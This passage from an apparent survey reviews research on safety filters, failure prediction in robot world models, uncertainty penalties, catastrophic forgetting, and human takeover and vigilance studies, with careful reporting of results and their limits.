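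Monitors also check many times per attempt. With 100 independent checks and a 5% false-alarm rate per check, 99.4% of successful attempts would trigger at least one false alarm. Reducing that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per check.

This is why the 2023 monitor makes a call only when it has flagged 5 states in a group of 10. If its errors were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per state would trigger a call in only about 0.006% of groups. But neighbouring images look almost the same, so errors come in runs and the rule prevents fewer false calls. Waiting for five flags also delays the call.

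### Filters that ask whether escape is still possible

Some accidents happen faster than a person can respond. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters, which override the robot directly. The filters build on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works backwards from failures to find the situations in which no action can prevent them.

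People label recorded images as safe or failed. A network then learns a margin ℓ(z) that should be positive when the latent state z is safe and negative when it is a failure. The training penalty is max(0, δ − ℓ) for a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ) for a failure, where δ is a small positive number. This penalty pushes the margins of the two groups apart and keeps the network from outputting zero everywhere.

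The margin describes only the present. To cover the future, the filter calculates a value V for each state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The value V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

For example, suppose a robot is pushing a glass across a table:

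| Situation | Margin ℓ | What the robot can still do | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass broken on the floor | −1 | Nothing | −1 |
| Glass tipping over the edge | 0.2 | Every action leads to the floor | min(0.2, −1) = −1 |
| Glass at rest near the edge | 0.3 | Leave it there | 0.3 |
| Glass sliding towards the edge | 0.5 | Brake (0.3) or keep pushing (−1) | min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3 |

When the glass tips, nothing has broken yet, so the margin is still positive, but the value already shows that it is too late. The filter therefore checks the value of the state that the proposed action would lead to. With a threshold of 0.1, it rejects "keep pushing", which leads to a state with a value of −1, and brakes instead. The value is the lowest margin over time, not a sum like ordinary rewards, so a fast delivery or any other gain cannot make up for a broken glass.

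A neural network learns to approximate V by trial and error inside the world model, which requires no accidents beyond those in the recordings. In one simulated attempt, the robot knocked over two blocks. The value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the margin turned negative at step 28, when they had fallen.

The filter's errors can be counted most clearly in a test with a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, because it is known exactly which states are safe. The filter misclassified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. When the filter steered, it kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting points where escape was possible. The labels came from the simulator.

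In the block task, the filter reduced the number of attempts that toppled a block from 18 of 50 to 10 of 50. In a real-world test, a robot lifted an open bag of Skittles. Before the test, people had marked the visible spills in 1,300 recordings. A policy that tended to lift the bag by its closed end spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter did not interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag well.

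Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on different bags. It still worked with other colours of Skittles bag but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, while the transition model had never learned how a stiff bag behaves. More spill labels for the old bag would not have fixed this.

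### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A world model's predictions can become too optimistic where it has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that the recordings never cover. The model predicts that the car will jump out of the region to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

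Their version, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It tries to separate disagreement caused by missing data from ordinary randomness, which more data wouldn't remove. With u as the disagreement, ε as its limit and κ as a positive scaling factor, the new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

The margin is therefore negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. The rest of the calculation is the same, so the filter steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations before the agent reaches them.

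To choose ε, Seo and colleagues measure disagreement on recordings that they kept out of training. They then tested what happens if the limit is slightly wrong, in a task where the recordings contained no failures at all:

| Limit on disagreement | Safe states refused | Unsafe states missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% |
| As calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% |

Raising the limit saved five percentage points of needless refusals and caused the filter to miss more than half of the danger.

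A larger test had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that the original filter let through, but it overrode five times as many actions. The cruder measure of uncertainty, which doesn't separate missing data from randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Caution reduced failures in this test, but penalties for uncertainty have increased collisions in other work.

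A failure rate of 20% is still high. Disagreement between the networks can't reveal an error they all share, and Seo and colleagues note that a model can be wrong about situations it has seen often. A weak grip would probably pass the unfamiliarity test if it looked like thousands of successful ones.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

UNISafe's calibration has a proven bound on false alarms, which occur when the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar. The proof doesn't limit how many dangers the filter misses, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations the model wasn't trained on.

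In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) use known hazards to limit how often a safety filter misses a new one. They define a hazard as an action after which a backup controller can no longer keep the robot safe. A classifier gives every proposed action a danger score. Suppose developers keep 99 hazards out of training, and the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of them. If the next hazard comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it scores lowest and the filter allows it is at most 1%.

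The bound holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor classifier has to refuse more safe actions to meet it. But the bound requires at least 19 hazards for a 5% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Hazards are easy to collect in a simulator. A real robot that meets one hazard in every 100 attempts would need about 9,900 attempts to collect 99.

The condition that new hazards come from the same source is also hard to meet. It fails for a stiff bag if all the calibration hazards involved soft bags, and it can fail after the policy is retrained. The calibration hazards must also not have been used to train the encoder or the classifier, so developers who add them to the training data need new ones for the next calibration. The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets and hazards, so a particular filter can do worse.

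Some needless refusals are unavoidable, because an encoder can give a safe and a dangerous situation nearly the same latent state. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. The overlap is the share of safe cases that are in a cell with at least one hazard. If 120 of 1,000 safe cases are in such cells, the overlap is 12%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 120 to stop every recorded hazard. (The filters they deploy can make finer distinctions within a cell.)

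One study compared three ways to use safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on the finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, or training a separate encoder on the labels alone. At the same guaranteed miss rate, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A world model learns what helps prediction most, which may not include the details that matter for safety.

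All these guarantees depend on how the data was labelled. The people who labelled the Skittles recordings marked visible spills, so a bag that tears without spilling would count as safe. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect calculation would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. They add that their practical version has no formal assurance.

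### Limits set in words or pictures

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure, but the owner of a household robot may want to add a limit at any time. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets people do this in ordinary sentences, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the system marks it as forbidden on a floor map. The system then recalculates which positions are safe, starting from its previous result to save time. Its motion model is a set of equations for a wheeled robot, not a learned world model.

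In two simulated homes and one real test, only this method, of those compared, respected both the walls and the spoken limits. The real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal instead of 18. The size of the forbidden area depended heavily on the instruction's wording. It was 0.83 times the true size when the instruction named "floormat and weights", but with "exercise station" it was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. The update took about three seconds, in which a robot at the simulator's top speed travels three metres. If an instruction came too late, the filter couldn't keep the robot out of the forbidden area entirely, but it still steered the robot out as fast as possible. Each instruction also adds to the forbidden area, and the method as described has no instruction for removing any of it.

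*AnySafe* (2025) makes the limits adjustable in safety filters that use learned world models. The user supplies an image of what to avoid, and the filter treats latent states that are similar enough to it as failures. The filter doesn't need retraining for a new image because it was already trained with many images from the recordings as possible limits. However, an image can be ambiguous. For example, a photo of a cup lying on a red cloth doesn't show whether the problem is the cup or the cloth.

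In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) give a safety filter a limit written as a sentence, together with the camera images. If the filter judges the robot's proposed action unsafe under that limit, it samples alternatives and picks the one closest to the proposal that it rates as safe. The researchers chose a separate filter partly because adding safety instructions to a robot policy's own prompt can have little effect. The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table. It transferred only partly to limits it had not seen in training, even though these were of familiar types. Nothing guarantees that the robot will obey a new limit, so it would be wise to test each one before relying on it.

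### Handing the decision to a learned agent

With a monitor, a person still has to make the correction. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) automates most corrections as well. It predicts the latent outcome of the robot's current action and estimates the task's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. It intervenes when progress falls short of an expected rate for several steps in a row, rather than after a single dip, because robots often lose progress briefly while they adjust a grip. It then looks up a similar past situation, finds a better state that the robot later reached, and steers the robot towards it.

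On five real tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% when the operator made all the corrections. The final success rate was 88% rather than 81%, measured over 20 trials per task. On two of the tasks, the trigger's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.882. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the trigger missed about 12% of the moments that called for help, and about 12% of its interventions were unnecessary.

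This trigger responds only when progress stalls, so it may miss a robot that is moving quickly and about to crush something. Deng and colleagues leave rare and unsafe failures to the human supervisor.

*UniIntervene++*, from October, replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training. The scheduler can leave control with the policy, guide the robot back to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a scripted routine, such as reopening the gripper and trying again. It receives a small penalty each time it uses help. It must also let the policy work alone at intervals, which gives the policy practice and the scheduler an updated measure of the policy's skill. On a task that involves moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

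People controlled the robot for only 0.77% of the steps, averaged over five tasks, and success reached 89.67%. But the policy often needed help, with automatic and human corrections together taking up 56.04% of the steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks tested without the scripted routine. People also had to write that routine and supply the demonstrations.

Neither study counts collisions or damage, so the results show less manual work but don't show whether safety improved. In *UniIntervene++*, the person kept as a fallback has to notice danger without being called. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes. People steered for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, and had to stay ready to step in for the rest of the time.

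## Tests of what world models get wrong about failure

If a world model doesn't predict a failure, a safety filter that relies on the model can't prevent it, and a person watching the model's imagined rollouts can't correct it. In MiraBench, Yang and colleagues tested whether robot world models predict failures. They took successful recorded actions and altered them so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. Then they had 12 model configurations generate what would happen next.

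The two-billion-parameter DreamDojo model showed the failure in 48.7% of cases. Further training on successful demonstrations raised its score for completing ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% but reduced the share of failures it showed to 23.1%. A version seven times as large showed 12.8% both before and after that training. The percentages are consistent with 39 test cases, which would mean the smaller model went from showing 19 failures to showing 9. Developers who tested only ordinary tasks would have seen a large improvement and missed this decline.

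### Can the model tell failure from success?

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recognise failure by comparing its predictions for successful and failing action sequences that start from the same situation. A low rate of false successes isn't enough to show this, because a model that always predicts failure has none.

Some world models output a value between 0 and 1 that should be high when the task is about to succeed. For these models, Xu and colleagues define optimism as the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5, and false alarms as the share of successful sequences with a value of 0.5 or less. They also report the gap between the average values of successes and failures. For models that only generate video, they check whether the last predicted image is closer to a recording of the real success or of the real failure.

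The tests covered four released models. Three were versions of Cosmos Policy, which generates actions, future images and values, and the fourth was Ctrl-World, which generates video from actions. On one suite of simulated tabletop tasks, Cosmos Policy gave failing sequences an average value of 0.601 and successful ones 0.603. When a success was randomly paired with a failure, the success had the higher value 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. On another suite, optimism was only 2.5%, but the model also rated 99.7% of the successes as failures. In the version for a two-armed robot, freezing the actions, reversing their order or opening both grippers changed the predicted value by less than 0.01.

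### Repair by replaying altered demonstrations

If the data contain only one action per situation, as ordinary demonstrations usually do, a predictor that ignores actions can fit every recorded outcome perfectly. If the data instead contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails, that predictor can do no better than assign each outcome a 50% probability, which gives a penalty of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 each time. A predictor that uses the action can bring both penalties close to zero.

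CureWM, the repair that Xu and colleagues propose, creates such contrasts. A program keeps the beginning of a successful demonstration and alters the rest in one of six ways, at several strengths. It then executes the altered sequence from the same starting point, in a simulator or on a robot, and records the outcome. The program labels a sequence a failure only if it fails when executed, because a slightly tilted wrist may still put the cup down safely. The model then trains on its original data plus 242 failures and 580 successes from these replays, with the same architecture and training objective.

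For the tabletop suite, the results on 484 failing replays and their successful counterparts were:

| Training | Optimism | Average value, failures | Average value, successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 79.1% | 0.601 | 0.603 | 0.002 |
| 140 of the robot's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |
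| CureWM, full data and longer training | 30.2% | 0.300 | 0.582 | 0.282 |

The robot's own failures lowered the predicted values of failures and successes almost equally, so the predictions became more pessimistic but hardly better at separating the two. This may be because the robot's failed attempts differed from its successes starting with the first movement, whereas an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared beginning may not fully explain the result.

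Accurate labels also matter. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence a failure without checking, the gap was 0.103 instead of 0.282. A person who marks every clumsy attempt as failed could do similar damage.

The size of the repair is uncertain. Optimism ranged from 30% to 43% across four training runs. The best run had a false-alarm rate of 38%, compared with 31% after ordinary further training. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training data.

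In a test on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down, a version of Ctrl-World trained only on successes predicted success-like outcomes for 27 of 30 failing sequences. After repair with CureWM, it did so for 10. Three people then judged videos for the first 15 sequences without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, 8 of the videos made before the repair showed a success, and none of those made after it did. The automatic measure had counted 13 and 6 for the same sequences, so it overstated the number of false successes but also showed a decrease after the repair.

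Better predictions did not make the robots better at their tasks. Across the four simulated suites, task success averaged 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% after the same amount of ordinary training. Using the predicted values to choose among several candidate actions brought no clear benefit either.

### Learning about failure without recording any

CureWM needs a simulator or a robot that can fail safely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, HF-WM, on altered action sequences without executing them. HF-WM generates four videos for each altered sequence. An automatic scorer rates how well the arm follows the actions, and a vision-language model answers eight questions about the physics and the picture, such as whether objects pass through each other. Training then shifts HF-WM towards the higher-scoring videos.

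Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM on 100 successful and 100 failed real attempts. They used another network to infer the actions from each generated video, then compared these with the actual actions. For OSCAR, the most accurate earlier model by this measure, the error was 0.445 on successes and 0.712 on failures. HF-WM's errors were nearly equal, at 0.328 and 0.336. But the failure training contributed little to the overall result, reducing the average error from 0.355 to 0.332. Earlier training on recordings of robots and people had already brought it down from 1.108.

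The two scores also can't establish what would really happen. If the gripper opens too early, a video passes the questions whether the object falls or the gripper keeps hold of it, as long as contact remains visible in the second case. Training of this kind can rule out impossible futures, but only a real attempt or an accurate simulator can show whether a weak grip holds a wet glass.

### Whether predictions follow the commanded action

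A model may also miss a failure because it doesn't reproduce the robot's movement correctly. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether the command produces the right arm movement and whether objects respond only to what the arm does. It trains six open models on three simulators and compares their predictions with what the simulators showed for the same commands.

In a cube-stacking task, a successful sequence of movements was disturbed more and more until it failed. In the simulator, it failed at a disturbance of 0.05. One world model kept predicting success until the disturbance was 7.5 times as large, and another until it was 36 times as large. A planner that relied on either model would treat many failing movements as safe.

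All six models also reproduced the movements of half-trained policies less accurately than those of well-trained ones, by 11 to 16 points out of 100. This is a problem for human feedback, because people most need accurate predictions when the robot is still making beginner's mistakes. In other tests, the scene looked as if the gripper would move an object, but the commands didn't produce the necessary contact. The models passed only 38.6% of these cases, and they often failed because they predicted that the object would move anyway.

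Ordinary test data can hide such faults. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) points out that recorded test drives resemble the training drives, so a model can predict them from the scene alone. It therefore adds 1,350 alternative routes through 150 recorded scenes, 450 each for common manoeuvres, rare manoeuvres and manoeuvres outside the training data. For robot arms, *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares the gripper's path in the generated video with its path when a simulator replays the same commands. *DreamTrue* (2026) instead has three annotators check 960 videos of altered actions for defects, without telling them which model made each video.

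Prediction errors can come from the software around the network. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) examines a navigation model whose software misread the recorded actions. Each additional 10 degrees of commanded turn produced about 7.4 degrees of turn in the predicted video with the misread actions, and about 9.7 with the correct ones. If people had compared the model's videos and no one had checked the software, training on those comparisons might have taught the network to compensate for a programming error.

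Existing demonstrations can also help a world model follow actions more accurately. *R2-WAM* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) generates several videos for each demonstrated action and tracks points on the robot in them. It then trains the model to avoid videos in which these points depart from the robot's recorded path. The repaired model evaluates new candidate actions, and the policy learns to avoid those with poor predicted progress. Together, the two stages raised average success on 50 simulated tasks from 90.5% to 93.8%. The repair stage checks only the robot's motion, and only for actions in the demonstrations, so it doesn't teach the model how objects behave when a grasp fails.

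### When avoiding uncertainty causes collisions

A world model is usually least reliable where it has little data, so many planners penalise plans on which several copies of the model disagree. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found that this penalty can make a robot less safe. In the simulation, a robot crosses a ten-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances with 32 laser beams and uses model predictive control to look ten steps ahead. With the same planner and world model, the collision rates were:

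| Penalty based on | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Over 200 episodes per condition, the uncertainty penalty raised the number of collisions from 52 to 68. If the episodes were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence may be stronger because every condition used the same starting positions and obstacles. The collision rate was 34% with the uncertainty penalty and 14% with the collision predictor, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

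The three replacement signals estimate danger more directly. The smallest distance is the closest the robot would come, at any planned position, to the obstacles it currently sees. Time to collision is the number of steps until the robot would be less than 40 centimetres from one of those obstacles. The collision predictor is a small network trained on about 50,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. All three still rely on the world model to predict where the robot will go.

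Uncertainty performed badly because it was hardly related to danger. Its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was 0.108, and the correlation was slightly negative near moving obstacles. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the model could predict the obstacle's path well, so the copies made similar predictions. Their predictions differed most in open areas with little data. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow, predictable passages.

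More accurate predictions did not help much either. Wang compared four world-model architectures whose prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two. Three of them earned statistically equivalent rewards, with collision rates between 12% and 18%. The fourth, an ensemble of three networks, predicted better than two of the others but collided in 38% of episodes. Giving one of the models 16 times as much data cut its error by 70%, but its collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. Human feedback that lowers average prediction error may therefore not make a robot any safer.

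Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything that matters and where the cost changes abruptly. When the robot sees everything and its surroundings change smoothly, uncertainty penalties work better. The alternative is also easy to use in this arena, since a laser measures almost exactly what the robot must avoid. No sensor works as directly for an instruction like "don't scratch the table". A learned predictor could cover such cases, but it needs examples of the harm or human labels of situations that lead to it.

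### What uncertainty is good for

Hansen and Wang (2026) report more favourable results in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again. The second measures how much a prediction fluctuates while the model generates it, and the third measures how much predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise. On 9,000 sequences kept out of training, each signal correlated at about 0.80 with the actual prediction error.

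They then used the first signal to choose what to record in ten unfamiliar tasks. After training on 50 recordings per task, the planner's score rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two results are compatible, because a prediction can be uncertain without being dangerous, as when a plastic bag blows in the wind. Danger can also be easy to predict, as when a pedestrian walks steadily towards the road. Uncertainty is therefore better suited to deciding where a model needs more data, which is how RENEW uses it to choose questions for people. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* makes similar use of disagreement to guide exploration and filter out unreliable imagined rollouts.

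A controller seems to need a separate estimate of harm as well as an estimate of uncertainty. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* penalises both predicted safety violations and uncertainty, and Seo and colleagues' filter also combines the two. An older paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), uses uncertainty about the collision forecast rather than about the next state. Nobody knows yet whether any of these methods would have reduced collisions in Wang's arena, though the experiment would take little effort.

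Wang advises testing a warning signal on labelled outcomes before using it. In the arena, uncertainty was higher for a random collision case than for a random safe one only 60% of the time, and Wang would reject any signal below 65%. The collision predictor reached 97% on the same measure.

### Forgetting during repair

Repairing one kind of prediction can damage others. The network uses the same weights in many situations, and each training step changes them to reduce the error on the current batch. If the batch contains only wet glasses, training doesn't penalise a change that makes predictions about drawers worse. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when every label is correct, as it did in RENEW's Sokoban comparison when queries were uniform.

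Xu and colleagues found a similar loss when they repaired the version of Cosmos Policy for simulated kitchens. The new replays covered grasping tasks but not drawers or doors. After 5,000 training steps, successes in 30 attempts fell from 28 to 17 for opening a drawer and from 30 to 23 for closing a double door, even though the training data still included 1,291 of the original recordings. After 20,000 steps, the scores recovered to 26 and 29. When they added drawer and door replays, the scores after 5,000 steps were 25 and 26.

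Forgetting was probably not the only cause. Cosmos Policy uses one network for predictions and actions, so training on failed replays also taught it to reproduce the failed actions. When the researchers excluded those actions from action training, door closing stayed at 30 of 30, but drawer opening still fell to 20.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old recordings into every update, but the proportions matter. Suppose a robot has 10,000 old recordings and 100 new ones. If training samples all recordings equally, the new ones make up only 1% of the data and may have little effect. If half of each batch is new, each new recording appears 100 times as often as each old one, and the network may memorise its details. HF-WM leaves the actions unaltered in half its failure-training samples, so that the model keeps training on ordinary predictions.

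In one example of replay, Hansen and Wang updated their model on ten old tasks and ten new ones together. Image reconstruction improved from 17.3 to 38.0 decibels on the new tasks (higher is better) and from 38.3 to 39.7 on the old ones. These figures measure only how well the model compresses and redraws images, not how well it predicts. They also cover only the ten old tasks used in the update, not the other 190 from the original training.

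Another remedy is to freeze part of the network. R2-WAM freezes the part that generates actions while it repairs the video predictions, then does the reverse. Freezing prevents forgetting in the frozen part but can prevent learning. When Hansen and Wang froze the encoder and decoder and updated only the transition model on the new tasks, the predictions were 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last image. When they updated everything on the same recordings, the predictions were 2.7 decibels better than repeating it.

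Both studies test a single round of updating, while a robot in use might go through dozens. If each weekly update reduced the model's accuracy on old tasks by 1%, 59% of the original accuracy would remain after a year. Real losses may not accumulate so steadily, but developers can only find out by repeating the old tests after every update, including the tests of old failures.

### What human corrections leave out

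When an operator takes over, they interrupt the robot's action, so the recording rarely shows what a bad action would have led to. For example, it may show a glass slipping in the gripper and then the operator rescuing it. A model trained on many such recordings may learn that slipping glasses usually reach the shelf. Discarding failed episodes, as TIDE does, removes the cases in which the rescue came too late. Failures that nobody notices stay in the data as successes.

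A model repaired for one kind of failure may still miss others. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilts out of the altered demonstrations, optimism on one set of wrist-tilt failures rose from 57.6% to 69.7%. Results on premature release improved even when they left it out, so some knowledge transfers, but not reliably. If operators correct only dropped objects, there is little reason to expect the model to learn about spills.

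Several of these repairs don't need a person to judge the robot. In simulation, a program can alter actions, execute them and record the outcomes. R2-WAM reuses existing demonstrations, and HF-WM relies on automatic scorers. *MEND* (2026) detects suspicious predictions without using labels and can store them for later training. But it looks for predicted states that don't resemble valid ones, so it would probably miss a false success that looks normal.

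People are still better at judging unusual cases. Co and colleagues showed videos of unusual actions to a vision-language model and to human annotators. The model accepted 91.7% of the videos as following the commanded action, while people accepted only 42.2%. If developers had used the model to select training data, it would have approved many of the errors they wanted to remove.

People also produce useful data when they explore without trying to do a task well. In Hansen and Wang's new tasks, 50 episodes of people playing with keyboard controls improved predictions more than 50 episodes from an expert policy or from the automatic search for uncertain situations. The planner scored 0.362 with both human play and expert data.

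Someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Researchers chose the six alterations that CureWM uses, and its simulator checks only whether the task succeeded. A robot that scrapes a cup along the table before putting it in the right place would pass that check, unless a person adds scratches to the things to record.

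## Studies of human supervisors and records from deployed systems

The person who decides what counts as a failure often also has to notice it and act before it does damage. Traffic researchers and psychologists have measured how well people do this, mostly by studying drivers of automated cars and volunteers who watch screens for rare events. Few of them studied robots, so their numbers apply to robot supervision only roughly.

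### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They measured takeover time from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who held a phone or another device took 3.61 seconds on average, and the others took 2.54. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 100 metres in the average time for drivers holding a device and 71 metres in the average time for the others.

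With practice, people responded faster: the second time they had to take over, they were one second quicker on average. This is a concern for safety because when a rare failure occurs, the supervisor has usually not faced that kind of failure before.

Almost all these experiments took place in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, with average response times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These takeovers were by test drivers, whose job was to expect problems. The averages also don't show that most people respond fairly quickly while a few take much longer. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed warning time suits everyone, and propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. Warning everyone very early doesn't solve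 the problem, because drivers may mistake an early warning for a false alarm.

PHIL's headset gives a robot operator 1.5 seconds of warning, which is short by these standards. But the operator is already watching the plan with a finger on the trigger, so they are more like a test driver than someone reading a phone.

Most of the driving experiments also gave a warning, and drivers took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond without one. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* studies unannounced failures and grades them by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. A similar scale would suit robots, because an operator has only a fraction of a second to catch a tipping glass but can fix a badly folded towel later.

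Drivers supervising an automated car can crash even while watching the road. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved aside and revealed a stationary object, which the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers crashed with their eyes on the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. In *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, Ljung Aust (2020) reports that only drivers with high trust in the car crashed, though their trust was reasonable after 30 minutes without an error.

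### Missing what seldom happens

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for brief, rare signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that the chance of detecting a signal fell as the watch went on. *Underload on the Road* summarises research that found most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. A robot training session of under an hour, like TIDE's, is therefore long enough for this decline to occur.

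Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, separated the effect of rare events from that of tiredness. Volunteers watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of the screen. Each dot was supposed to turn away just before reaching the object, and volunteers had to press a button to deflect any that didn't. Half the relevant dots failed to turn in one condition, and only 6% did in the other. Each condition lasted about 30 minutes.

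When failures were frequent, volunteers missed 29% of them in the first block and about 17% later. The miss rate rose from 40% to as much as 76% when failures were rare. Each rare-failure block contained only two failures per person, so any single block's rate is uncertain, but the miss rates in the two conditions clearly moved in opposite directions. Volunteers did the same task for the same length of time in both conditions, so time alone can't explain the difference.

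When failures are rare, people could become worse at seeing them or merely less willing to report them. Suppose an operator's impression of trouble on each robot attempt is a number that averages 0 when all is well and 2 when something is wrong, with a standard deviation of 1. An operator who steps in whenever the number exceeds 1 catches 84% of failures and interrupts 16% of good attempts. If the operator raises that threshold to 1.8, the rates fall to 58% and 4%, even though the operator can still see failures as well as before.

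Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. Rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller.

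A higher threshold reduces the total number of mistakes. If 1% of 10,000 attempts fail, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.8 in the example adds 26 missed failures and prevents about 1,200 needless interruptions. The change is harmful if a missed failure is more than about 46 times as bad as an interruption, which is true of injuring someone but not of dropping a towel.

The threshold moved further when people learned after every image whether they had been right. An operator beside a robot gets much the same feedback, since every attempt that ends well confirms the decision not to step in. People who label recorded clips usually get none. Caruso and colleagues cite classification experiments in which people without feedback did the reverse and widened a category as examples of it became rarer. As a robot improves, its live operator may therefore let more faults pass while a clip labeller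 starts objecting to behaviour that used to be acceptable. (In visual search, withholding feedback has removed the first effect without reliably producing the second.)

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes a main cause other than the threshold: searchers think of something else more often when targets are rare. Shorter shifts should reduce mind wandering, while planted test cases might work better on a threshold by making failures seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests planted cases, but describes the effect as hard to reduce in earlier work.

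It is also uncertain how much of the decline over time occurs in real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of the subject, of which only four took place at work, with mixed results. Submarine-hunting radar operators performed worse after 30 minutes, but 16 operators who watched live air traffic mixed with simulated data did not. There is more evidence outside the laboratory for the effect of rarity itself, including among trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* suggests that high stakes don't remove this effect.

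### The same step, praised and punished

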